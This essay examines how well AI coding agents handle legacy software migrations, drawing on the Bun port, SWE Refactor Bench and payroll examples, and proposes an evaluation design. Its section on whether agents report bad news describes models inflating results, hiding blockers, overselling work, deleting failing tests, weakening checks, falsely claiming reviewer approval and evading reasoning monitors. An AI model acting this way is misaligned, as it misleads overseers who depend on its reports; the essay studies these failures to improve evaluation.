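Missing requirements and misleading progress reports carry over to AI agents. Agents make it much cheaper to start again and reduce how long other development has to stop. They still have coordination problems, but different ones, and there is almost no evidence on how they handle data conversion or cutover. People disagree about how much these changes matter because they disagree about why organisations fail at migrations.

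### Requirements outside the code

An agent can read a large program much faster than a person, so rules that exist only in the code should be less of an obstacle than they were, though they still are one. The agent that moved the Visual Basic system had all the source code but left out 28% of the items the engineer had listed. A better model or a second pass might find most of the missing items.

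Reading the code better does not help when a rule isn't in it. If payroll's 6 pm deadline for new pay rates exists only in the mainframe's schedule, an agent that has only the COBOL will miss it, as a human programmer would. Chesterman thought IBM should have watched Queensland's payroll clerks at work. For an agent, someone would have to do the equivalent by providing the schedules and real records and letting it question the clerks. Since agents can start writing code on the first day, an employer may be even more tempted to skip this step than Queensland was.

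### Coordination

Parallel agents coordinate through shared files and written instructions instead of meetings and contracts. This can go wrong quickly, as when Bun's agents began undoing each other's work, but it can also be quick to fix. Sumner could give his agents new instructions and separate copies of the project, while Queensland and IBM had to keep changing their contract. Bun is only one project, though, and the person who knew its code best was watching, whereas Mistral's agents got stuck when nobody was there to help.

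A single agent can also lose track of its own earlier work. In a long session, summaries replace the older parts of the record. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that these summaries can leave out why a fix failed or how part of a program behaves. An agent might change the rounding in a payroll program, discover that this breaks the pension file, and try the same change again two summaries later. Human projects have a similar problem when experienced staff leave. OpenAI's solution is to let the model keep notes that stay intact when the session is summarized.

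None of this helps an employer to coordinate with its bank, its pension fund or the staff who have to approve the changes.

### The cost of starting again

A team that has spent a year on a system has a strong reason to keep it, even if the tests go badly. That reason is weaker when agents do the work, because starting over costs less. Krieger threw away two complete versions of his tool before keeping the third, and the 12 Visual Basic features cost about $50 in total.

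If each attempt at the payroll port has a 25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. The real chance is probably lower, because an agent that misunderstands a rule once may well misunderstand it every time. In SWE Refactor Bench, a few projects accounted for most of the successes. The employer also needs a way to tell which of the eight attempts succeeded.

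Agents are not very good at deciding when to start again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to investigate the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents were poor at backing out of dead ends and managing their resources, and they drifted from their instructions. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. Research questions are more open-ended than a migration, so agents might do better with a working original to compare against. But in Krieger's project and at Mistral, people decided when to throw the work away.

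### Frozen development, data and cutover

A faster migration shortens the period in which a team has to stop improving the old system or make every change twice. If payroll software changes as often as the COBOL financial software that Kemerer and Slaughter studied, a three-year migration would have to handle about 3,600 changes. A migration as long as Bun's, measured from the first day to the stable release, would have to handle about 360. The reduction would be smaller if the employer had to run both systems through a full tax year before trusting the new one.

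Agents are largely untested on data conversion and cutover. The Visual Basic system kept its old database, American Express used no customer data, and Bun had no customer records to convert. The benchmarks do not include a live switch. Agents could probably write conversion scripts and rehearse them many times on copies of the data, which would make a failure like Phoenix's faulty records less likely. But the final switch may be impossible to undo. TSB would have had no practical way to return to the old system even if agents had written its software.

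### Do agents report bad news?

People working on software projects often hide bad news until late. Phoenix's executives approved the list of people that outside reviewers could interview, and SABIS told TSB it was ready when some of the work was unfinished. People may do this to protect a job or a contract. An agent has neither, but it can still give a false impression of success, and several 2026 studies found agents doing this.

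#### Epoch AI's research test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

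Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. To see why this is misleading, suppose a payroll run takes anywhere from 50 to 70 minutes, depending on how busy the computer is. An agent makes a change that has no effect, runs payroll ten times and reports the fastest time, which will average about 52 minutes. The useless change then appears to have cut payroll time by 14% from the usual 60 minutes.

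Both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, according to the records of their work. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measurements, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

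The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods had little effect or relied on existing work. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in training, based its solution on that method and did not mention it. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but that researchers had to check every result.

A migration leaves less room for this kind of exaggeration, because a payroll amount is either right or wrong. An agent could still mislead the employer by omission. For example, it could truthfully report that all tests pass without mentioning that it wrote the tests itself and that none of them covers corrections to earlier months' pay.

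#### OpenAI's tests of unreported obstacles

In November 2026, OpenAI tested two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

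In the payroll migration, an agent comparing March's pay in the two systems might find that the file of March tax codes is missing. If it uses February's codes for both systems, the results may match. The employer would then wrongly believe that the new system had passed a test on March's data.

OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. This is encouraging because instructions are much easier to change than a model. But some omissions remain, and an employer that runs the same models in other software would not automatically get the same instructions.

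The tests may also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thinks it means that similar scores probably indicate worsening alignment.

#### How often it happens in real work

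In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to check 8,600 real coding sessions for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. Some sessions came from a public collection and others from Transluce, the organisation where Zhang works. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions but only 0.1% of Transluce's.

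In one of the public examples, a small migration, an agent had to convert a set of tests after removing a feature. It deleted a test that kept failing and noted the deletion in its private reasoning, but then reported that it had converted the tests and marked that stage complete.

Severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions adds up over a long project. In a migration that takes 500 sessions, we would expect nine cases at this public rate. At Transluce's rate we would expect half a case, or about a 39% chance of at least one if sessions are independent. The large gap between the two rates makes it hard to predict what any particular employer would see. The study's sessions also came from different models doing different work, so we can't use them to determine which model is most honest.

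Zhang also found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions and almost none of Transluce's. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes. This matters for projects like Bun, which relied on agents to review each other's work.

#### Are agents' reports easier to check?

An agent's misleading report should be easier to expose than a manager's. Software can save every command the agent ran and every test result, and a reviewer can run the tests again. Epoch AI's researchers found the repeated training runs this way, while Phoenix's reviewers depended on interviews. Agents also work quickly, so a false report may come to light in days instead of years.

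The employer still has to keep the records and let somebody independent read them. The agent's reasoning may become less useful as evidence, because OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read their reasoning. Commands and test results don't depend on what the model writes about itself. Managers can still hide what an agent tells them, even if its report is honest.

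### Would better coding fix the organisation?

On one view, most migrations fail for organisational reasons, so better coding leaves the main causes in place. The official inquiries strongly support this view. Managers in Queensland, in Canada and at TSB launched systems after warnings or incomplete tests, and faster programmers would not have made them listen. Faster coding could even make matters worse if managers respond by promising earlier dates or adding features.

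The opposing view is that organisations behave badly partly because coding is slow and expensive, so fast, cheap coding removes the conditions that made them fail. Phoenix's executives, for example, dropped functions to stay within budget and launched without a trial because rescheduling it would have caused a delay. The Auditor General blamed management, but the executives would have had much less reason to drop the functions if building them had taken a few weeks and cost little. Requirements also have less time to change during a shorter project, and changing requirements were one of the FBI's main problems.

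An inquiry can blame management without establishing whether managers would have chosen differently if the engineering had been cheap, so its findings do not settle the dispute. The second view explains Phoenix's missing functions better than it explains the understaffing of its pay centre, because the centre was part of a plan to save money. It explains little about TSB's decision to test only one data centre, because nobody raised that decision with senior managers.

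Bloomberg's results partly fit both views. Owners accepted a larger share of the changes in the campaign with better automatic checks. If the checks caused much of that difference, part of what looks like organisational delay is a technical problem. But even in that campaign, owners had left more than half of the changes undecided when the study ended.

The organisational view would gain support if organisations using agents finished the code in weeks but still missed cutover dates, abandoned projects and launched faulty systems about as often as before. It would also gain support if well-run organisations did much better than badly run ones with the same agents.

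The opposing view would gain support if serious failures fell at organisations that adopted agents without changing how they manage projects. If that view is right, those organisations should also cut fewer functions, hold more trial migrations and postpone a launch more readily when a test fails. If they saved money on code but still skipped the trials, that would count against it. Any comparison would need to allow for the possibility that the first organisations to use agents were already better managed.

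## What does a finished migration prove about an AI's ability?

A finished migration shows that AI agents can do a lot of engineering when they can check their work against the original software. It is weaker evidence that they can work unsupervised or handle projects where they have no such reference.

Two results from August 2026 seem to conflict. The first stable version of Bun's Rust port came out on 20 August, after agents had translated more than half a million lines of code. Five days later, Hong and colleagues published the results of SWE Refactor Bench, in which agents failed 492 of 520 attempts (about 95%).

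### Why Bun succeeded when most benchmark attempts failed

The two tests of AI had very different conditions.

| | Bun | SWE Refactor Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Human help | One engineer for most of 11 days | None |
| Tests used to judge the work | Visible to the agents | Hidden |
| Cost of the model | About $165,000 | $144 per task or less, on average |
| Time | 11 days to the merge | 6 to 30 hours |
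| Lines of original code | 535,496 | 4,400 to 39,800 for language migrations |
| Bugs found later | The team fixed them | The score fell, often to zero |
| Line-by-line translation | Intended | The audit could reject it |

Seeing the tests probably helped the agents a lot. When the team first ran Bun's full test suite on its servers, nearly a quarter of the test files failed. If the agents had been unable to see those tests and had submitted their work then, it would have scored zero on a benchmark. But they could see what had failed, and the servers tested 135 builds before the merge.

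Many attempts on SWE Refactor Bench might have benefited from the same information. In 140 of them, the program passed at least 99% of the fixed checks but not all, typically failing 12 or 13. In 18, it failed exactly one. The agents had the original program and could have looked for these differences themselves, so hidden tests measure how well agents find differences on their own, which Bun's agents did not have to do as well.

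Human steering is harder to assess because nobody has repeated Bun's port without Sumner. On their own, the agents might have kept erasing each other's work, or finished with functions that compiled but did nothing. They might also have noticed these problems eventually.

Claude Opus 5 cost about $75 per task at its best setting, which would be less than 2 cents per line even for the smallest language migration, compared with 31 cents for Bun. But within the benchmark, spending more did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower at a setting that cost $19.10 per task than at one that cost $7.70. Bun's money paid for repeated review and repair, which may be more useful than having one agent reason for longer.

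SWE Refactor Bench also did not test the pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 that did much of the work on Bun. Hong and colleagues reported every attempt, while companies tend to publicise the projects that work. Seven of the benchmark's 20 projects had at least one accepted migration, so reporting only the best attempts would have given a figure much higher than 5%.

### How would Bun have scored on the benchmark?

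If SWE Refactor Bench had included Bun, the version Sumner merged on 14 May would most likely have scored zero.

The audit could have passed or failed Bun's port. Sumner wanted the Rust to look as if a tool had translated it from Zig, and the audit rejected translations of the C program cmark for following the original statement by statement. Only 6 of 26 attempts at cmark passed. But 20 of 26 passed when agents moved acorn, a program that analyses JavaScript, from JavaScript to Rust. Bun's port also made real use of Rust, whose automatic cleanup fixed some memory leaks.

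The port would have had more trouble with the fixed checks, which record what the original program does, including its faults. If a check had covered the deeply nested settings file that only the Rust version could read, Bun would have lost its whole score because of the improvement.

The Rust version also had 19 regressions. In one, it crashed on certain text files ending with a stray byte that the Zig version had ignored. In another, the command for updating packages displayed the name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Even if the fixed checks had missed all 19, each opposing agent would have had an hour to find one. When these agents refuted a migration in the real benchmark, they took a median of 17 minutes.

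Bun's migration would also have exceeded the benchmark's time limit, because the Rust code did not yet compile 30 hours after the agents saved their first changes. The limit would be unfair for a program more than 13 times the size of the benchmark's largest language migration, but a longer limit would not have removed the regressions.

A benchmark score of zero for Bun would mean only that the port could not replace the original without further work, which the team expected and had people to do. An employer with nobody to repair a faulty payroll system should give more weight to the benchmark, while one with a good engineering team may learn more from the Bun port.

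### Does an exact standard make migrations too easy?

One objection to using migrations as a test of general ability is that the agent always has a definition of success. Bun's agents had lists of compiler errors and test failures, and they could work through both without deciding what a good program would be.

Most engineering has no such list. Suppose the employer wants a new payslip that staff find easy to understand. The agent has no original to match, and a payslip with all the right numbers can still confuse people. An agent that ports the payroll program perfectly might design a poor payslip.

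Some evidence supports this objection. Owen and Bye found that models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. Even skills that are easy to test do not advance together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, but the best model for one kind of work may not be the best for another.

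In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task.

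In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In a payroll migration, comparing the new system's payslips with the original's would expose a similar mistake at once, because blank payslips would not match completed ones.

In November, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard for employees either. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index.

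In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, which is consistent with the objection. But the tasks were few and came from one organisation, and people's first drafts often need revision too. The average also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

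An exact standard does not guarantee that an agent will finish a migration. Claude Opus 5 had the best results in SWE Refactor Bench, but even at its best setting, only a quarter of its migrations were acceptable. The standard helps most after the first attempt, because a failed check can go straight back to the agent, whereas a person has to explain a flaw such as a cluttered chart.

### When a migration is stronger evidence

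The main reply to the objection is that the standard is exact only for inputs that somebody tests. Choosing those inputs takes judgement, especially when the documentation is poor, and engineers need the same skill for many other tasks.

The reply is strongest for migrations in poor conditions. A success is good evidence of an ability if agents without that ability would rarely have succeeded. Suppose we initially estimate a 50% chance that an agent can run long projects on its own. The table uses invented success rates to show how much one successful migration should change that estimate.

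| | Succeeds if it has the ability | Succeeds if it does not | Our estimate after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests and an expert's help | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| No tests, poor documentation, no help | 50% | 5% | 91% |

A successful migration with good tests and an expert's help barely changes the estimate of an agent's ability, because the tests and the expert could have made up for what the agent lacked. Success with poor tests and no expert changes the estimate a lot, but the published migrations of poorly tested systems include no clear example of this. Mistral's agents needed an engineer to step in, and the agent that worked alone on the Visual Basic system left out more than a quarter of the listed behaviour.

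### How METR's time horizon works

METR calculates its time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI can handle, in four basic steps:

1. People with relevant skills attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so times of two and eight hours give four hours.
2. The AI attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the AI's success rate falls as the human time rises.
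4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how steeply success falls. If h is four hours and k is 1, the AI succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour, which matters more to an employer who needs reliable work.

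METR's early estimates of time horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, a model from April 2025. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days under the previous version of its tests. At that pace, starting from o3, the best models would have reached about 40 hours by November 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, and it already exceeds the longest task in METR's March set.

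Horizon estimates are least certain for the strongest models. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the few tasks it fails determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in how it fitted the curve had reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

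The human times are another weak point. In METR's original tests, people had up to eight hours, and the average excluded those who gave up or ran out of time. If a task takes most people ten hours, only the fastest will finish in eight, and the task will look shorter than it is. People who have little to gain from speed may also work more slowly than they could.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different definition of time horizon, based on the point at which people start to outperform the AI. Under this definition, the result can depend heavily on how well people perform. The headline figure is equivalent to about 844,000 years, but if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the paper's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 35.9 minutes. METR's own definition is less fragile, but it also depends on how fast people work.

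A horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the test. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, which is very different from spending months working out payroll rules with the people who use them.

### Does Bun imply a three-year horizon?

Sumner estimated that Bun's port would have taken three engineers about a year. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that is 6,000 hours, or 150 times the extrapolated horizon of 40 hours. At METR's rate of doubling, models would need more than two and a half years to go from 40 hours to 6,000. The two figures probably measure different things, although models may instead have improved faster than the trend.

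Nobody timed three engineers doing the port. Sumner's estimate implies that each would translate about 710 lines a working day, which is fast even for mechanical work, so the true time could be longer. It could also be shorter, because Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, without AI, and translating a program is easier than designing one. For the gotree task in MirrorCode, the highest estimate of the human time was 8.5 times the lowest. If Sumner's estimate is equally uncertain, with 6,000 hours as the geometric midpoint, the port could take the engineers from about 2,000 to 17,000 hours.

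The agents also split up the work. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so 6,000 hours comes to about four hours per file, including debugging. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of translating any one file correctly. The chance of getting every file right the first time is practically zero. But if the tests reveal every faulty file and the attempts are independent, fewer than one file should still be wrong, on average, after up to five attempts at each. With good enough tests, agents that can each handle a few hours of work could therefore finish a project of several thousand hours.

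This simplifies what happened, because Bun's tests missed some faults and many problems involved several files. Somebody also had to divide up the work. People split up large projects too, so the port could reasonably count as one very long task if the agents had planned and supervised it themselves. But they shared that job with Sumner, who decided to port everything at once and watched for problems, while Claude edited the agents' instructions when he asked.

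MirrorCode comes closer to measuring a horizon because its agents work without help, but its human times are still estimates. A 50% horizon also requires a success rate as well as a task length, and Bun is a single success. To know whether agents have a three-year horizon, researchers would need to know how often agents finish projects of that size, counting unreported attempts.

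## How should an AI's migration work be evaluated?

A good test would give agents whole private systems to migrate, set the rules in advance, and keep counting faults for months after the switch. It would also need about 20 migrations, because a handful could easily include none of the rare disasters that make IT projects risky. No published test appears to do all of this, but parts of it already exist.

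| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose private systems of varied age and test quality | Scores that depend on memorised code or unusually good tests |
| 2. Fix the target, budget and acceptance rule in advance | Choosing a flattering standard once the results are in |
| 3. Log every human intervention | Crediting the AI with an engineer's work |
| 4. Check that the new technology has replaced the old | Accepting an untouched or wrapped copy |
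| 5. Compare outputs on hidden tests and replayed real inputs | Accepting code that only fits the tests the agent saw |
| 6. Rehearse data conversion, cutover and return | Finding out on the day that there is no way back |
| 7. Run both systems side by side | Missing events that the saved inputs do not contain |
| 8. Count regressions for at least six months | Treating the launch as the end of the work |
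| 9. Have other engineers change the new code | Accepting a program that nobody can maintain |
| 10. Repeat on enough systems and publish the worst cases | Mistaking luck for reliability |

### Choosing the systems

Models are less likely to have memorised private code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that in 2025, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the benchmark's public coding tasks but 14.9% of those from private commercial code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%, respectively. The private tasks may also have been harder, so memorisation might not explain the whole difference.

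A newer benchmark, Real-SWE, uses only private code. Specific Labs licensed production code from businesses and set ten tasks based on their engineers' work (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). In one, a billing service is sending invoices without tax, and the agent has to fix this for businesses that each handle tax differently, some through an outside tax service. The instructions are one paragraph long, and the agent must work out the rest from the code and the connected services. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%.

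Real-SWE is only a partial model for testing migrations, because most of the work it describes changes systems without moving them to a different technology. Outsiders also can't inspect the private code to check whether the tasks are fair, and Specific Labs has products to sell.

The systems should vary in age and in the quality of their tests, since an agent that succeeds with good tests may fail without them. A sample of 20 might include five older systems with good tests, five older ones with poor tests, and the same split among newer ones. The evaluators should choose the systems at random from those whose owners have agreed in advance to let the outcome be published. Otherwise, owners might withdraw systems whose migrations failed.

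### Setting the rules first

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating exactly which ability a test measures and what a success would show. Its example is a C compiler that Anthropic's agents built. Enthusiasts admired how much expert work the agents had done in days, while critics compared the result with what a good compiler engineer would produce.

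Evaluators should decide in advance whether a line-by-line translation counts as a successful migration. They should also set limits on money, time and human help, and record the agent's progress at several levels of spending. Before starting, the agent should forecast its cost, finishing date and chance of success.

In October 2024, Canada's government moved its troubled pay system, Phoenix, from IBM's DB2 database to an Oracle database. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Final Assurance Report Audit of Payroll Validation* describes the acceptance rule, which officials had approved for an earlier upgrade. Gross pay had to match within three cents on 99% of cheques and net pay on 95%, and no more than 0.01% of cheques could have an unexplained difference in net pay. In the comparison the auditors checked, gross pay matched on 99.99% of cheques and net pay on 99.95%. Nineteen cheques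 (0.0041%) had unexplained differences.

The auditors also noticed that errors cancelled out in some of the team's totals. If one employee gets $100 too much and another gets $100 too little, the total difference is zero, even though both were paid the wrong amount. Evaluators should add up the size of each error, which gives $200. The problem did not affect whether the Phoenix migration met its rule, but it could hide serious faults in another project.

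### Recording human help

In a test by Kapoor and colleagues, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was the agent's fault, because it could not find login details that the researchers had provided. The researchers acknowledge that not blaming the agent for the crash was a judgement call. An intervention log should therefore describe what happened, who helped and for how long, so that readers can make that judgement themselves.

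Answering an agent's questions is different from helping it with the engineering. If an agent asks about the lost 1988 pay agreement, it is asking for information a human engineer would also have needed. But Sumner was helping with the engineering when he noticed that Bun's agents were erasing each other's work and changed their instructions.

The log should also cover what the agent does when nobody is helping. In the App Store test, the agent made up a phone number to fill in Apple's form. Apple still approved the app, even though its sound switch did nothing. The owner of a legacy system could also approve a migration without noticing its faults.

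*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning is especially important because it often reveals intentions before the agent acts on them. Evaluators should also save the commands and test results, in case the reasoning is misleading.

Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to publish their logs, which is difficult when the code is private. As a compromise, an independent reviewer could read the full logs in confidence and publish a list of the interventions.

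### Checking the new program

The completeness check comes first, to rule out an unchanged copy of the original code. If a language model does the checking, people should review its close decisions. SWE Refactor Bench used the majority of three answers, and Hong and colleagues found that 35 of the 340 passing attempts would have failed if one dissenting answer had been enough to fail them.

Next, the evaluators replay real inputs from past years and compare the results. They should give the agent some of these inputs and hide the rest. If the agent repairs its code after learning which hidden inputs failed, those inputs are no longer a fair test, so the evaluators need a second hidden set to test the repaired version.

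The comparison between the old and new systems should include everything that could affect somebody, not just the main output. In one situation, the original SQLite database deletes two temporary files, but a version that an agent moved to another platform deletes only one. Ferenczi and colleagues say that before a system goes live, its owners should check whether the comparison covers the risks of that migration. For payroll, the comparison would include rounding, the order of payments in the bank file and corrections to earlier months.

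The version that passes should be the version that goes live. During the last Phoenix comparison, the team found a coding error and fixed it in a second copy of the system. The team recommended this copy for launch but, citing time and money, did not produce the detailed files for its last four checkpoints, so the auditors could not confirm that it met the rule. The department says several pay periods have since gone well, but nobody could have been sure before the launch that they would.

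### Rehearsing the switch

Canada is preparing to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, a commercial system, and is doing several things it skipped when it introduced Phoenix. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes cleaning employee records and moving them early, while keeping the data in Phoenix until Dayforce is fully in place. Staff compare what the two systems would pay the same employees for the same periods. Three organisations will switch before the rest.

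Early rehearsals also show which existing errors the team needs to fix first. Global News reports that Canada's auditor general warned the backlog of Phoenix transactions could introduce similar errors into the new system. An agent that copied every record exactly would copy those errors too.

Rehearsing a return to the old system is harder than keeping a backup. If an employer switches on Monday and has to go back on Thursday, somebody must transfer three days of new hires, raises and new bank details to the old system. Evaluators should time this transfer on a copy and check that it can finish before payday. The 2024 Phoenix migration had no way back to the old database.

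After the rehearsals, both systems calculate pay, but only the old one sends out money. Running them side by side can still miss rare events. If a rule applies about once a year at unpredictable times, it has a 22% chance of coming up in three months and a 63% chance in a full year. Replaying old records helps, but it doesn't test how today's bank or pension fund will react to a new file.

### After the launch

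Evaluators should count regressions for at least six months, and longer if the system has important yearly events. They also need to know the original system's error rate. If clerks used to correct two payslips in every thousand, a similar rate after the switch is not a regression.

A program can give the right answers and still be hard to change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was correct, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of that message would go there.

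Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is a newer version of this benchmark. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours preparing each task and decided which faults would stop them from accepting a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Some criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A solution that passes can still lose points for quality, so these scores are not acceptance rates.

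Maintainers' standards would be a useful addition to a migration test, but they are imperfect. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because reviewers found problems in unusual cases. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in which skills the benchmark rewards.

A more direct test is to have engineers who did not do the migration change the new code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants that could serve as a template. Some participants added a feature to a Java program, with or without an AI assistant. Others, assigned at random, then extended the results without AI. Whether the first group had used AI made no significant difference to how long this took or to the quality of the code. The experiment ran in late 2024, before coding agents were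 common, so it is weak evidence about code that agents write on their own.

A human team could port one part of the system that the agents have also ported. Outside engineers would then make the same changes to both versions. Comparing the new Java with the old COBOL would be less informative, because the engineers might know one language better.

### A 200,000-line payroll system

Suppose the employer's COBOL program has 200,000 lines, pays 12,000 people a month and exchanges files with a dozen other systems. It has few tests, but the employer has saved three years of inputs and payslips. The target is Java on ordinary servers, and a line-by-line translation is acceptable if no COBOL remains. The agents may spend up to $100,000.

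The agents see the first year of payslips. The evaluators use the second year to score the first submission and the third to score the repaired version, so each set contains 144,000 payslips and the end of a tax year. Net pay must match to the cent unless the employer approves the difference in writing. The trial counts as a disaster if the employer abandons it, if it costs more than twice the forecast, or if more than 1% of employees get the wrong pay in any month.

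The results below are invented, and human time costs $100 an hour.

| Measure | Agent's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden payslips matching at first | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Hidden payslips matching after repairs | 100% | 99.996% |
| Cost of the model | $60,000 | $85,000 |
| Time until the team merges the code | 21 days | 34 days |
| Time until the new system pays everyone | 6 months | 8 months |
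| Hours spent rescuing the agents | 20 | 90 |
| All human hours | 1,500 | 2,600 |
| Serious regressions in the next six months | 0 | 2 |
| Largest error in one person's pay | None | $1,900 |

At first, 720 payslips were wrong. After repairs, six still differed from the originals, in each case because the old program had underpaid someone and the employer decided to correct this. The new program therefore met the acceptance rule.

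One of the two regressions caused 40 people, 0.3% of employees, to lose an allowance when they changed offices mid-month. This was below the limit for a disaster. The total cost was $345,000, 64% more than the forecast of $210,000. An employer might reasonably call this a success, though the agents were too optimistic about almost everything.

The evaluators should report the share of migrations accepted across all the trials and compare it with the agents' forecasts. If the agents gave themselves a 90% chance of success each time but met the acceptance rule in only 12 of 20 trials, they were badly overconfident.

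An evaluation should also report the worst cases alongside the average. An average overrun of 30% could mean that every migration went 30% over budget, or that 17 of 20 finished on budget and the other three cost three times their budget. An employer that could survive a 30% overrun might not survive paying three times its budget.

### How many migrations are enough?

If each migration goes badly wrong with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no disasters in n trials is

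P(no disasters) = (1 − p)^n

Flyvbjerg and Budzier found extreme overruns in about one IT project in six. At that rate, five trials would include no disasters 40% of the time, and 20 trials would include none 2.6% of the time. The last column of the table below gives the highest disaster rate at which there would still be no disasters at least 5% of the time.

| Trials | Chance of no disasters if the rate is one in six | Highest rate compatible with no disasters |
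|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 45% |
| 10 | 16% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 6% |

Twenty trials without a disaster would therefore be fairly good evidence that the agents' disaster rate is below one in six, but the true rate could still be as high as one in seven. Detecting rarer disasters takes far more trials. Under the power law for IT costs, about 3.2% of projects cost more than five times their estimate, and it would take 93 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

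A rule that allows no disasters would also reject many good agents. An agent that had a disaster in one migration in 12, half the rate for IT projects, would still have an 82% chance of at least one disaster in 20 trials. Evaluators should report the number of disasters and the range of disaster rates consistent with that number, instead of a pass or fail.

Because agents tend to repeat their mistakes, a second attempt at the same migration adds less evidence than a new one. Real-SWE ran each model eight times on each of its ten tasks, for a total of 80 attempts. A standard formula gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

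N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where N is the total number of attempts, m is the number per task and r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If r is 0.5, the 80 attempts are worth about 18 independent ones. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra was only four successes out of 80, so it could easily be chance.

### What smaller tests can replace

At $345,000 each, 20 payroll migrations would cost $6.9 million. The model accounts for only a quarter of that, so cheaper AI would not reduce the total much. But some owners have to migrate anyway, and for them the only extra cost is what the evaluators add.

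Another way to save money is to take all 20 systems through the first five steps but only a few through a live switch. If stopping after the comparison of outputs cut the human time to 600 hours, each trial would cost $145,000 and all 20 would cost $2.9 million. This design would measure the agents' coding fairly well, but it would include too few live switches to show how often they go wrong.

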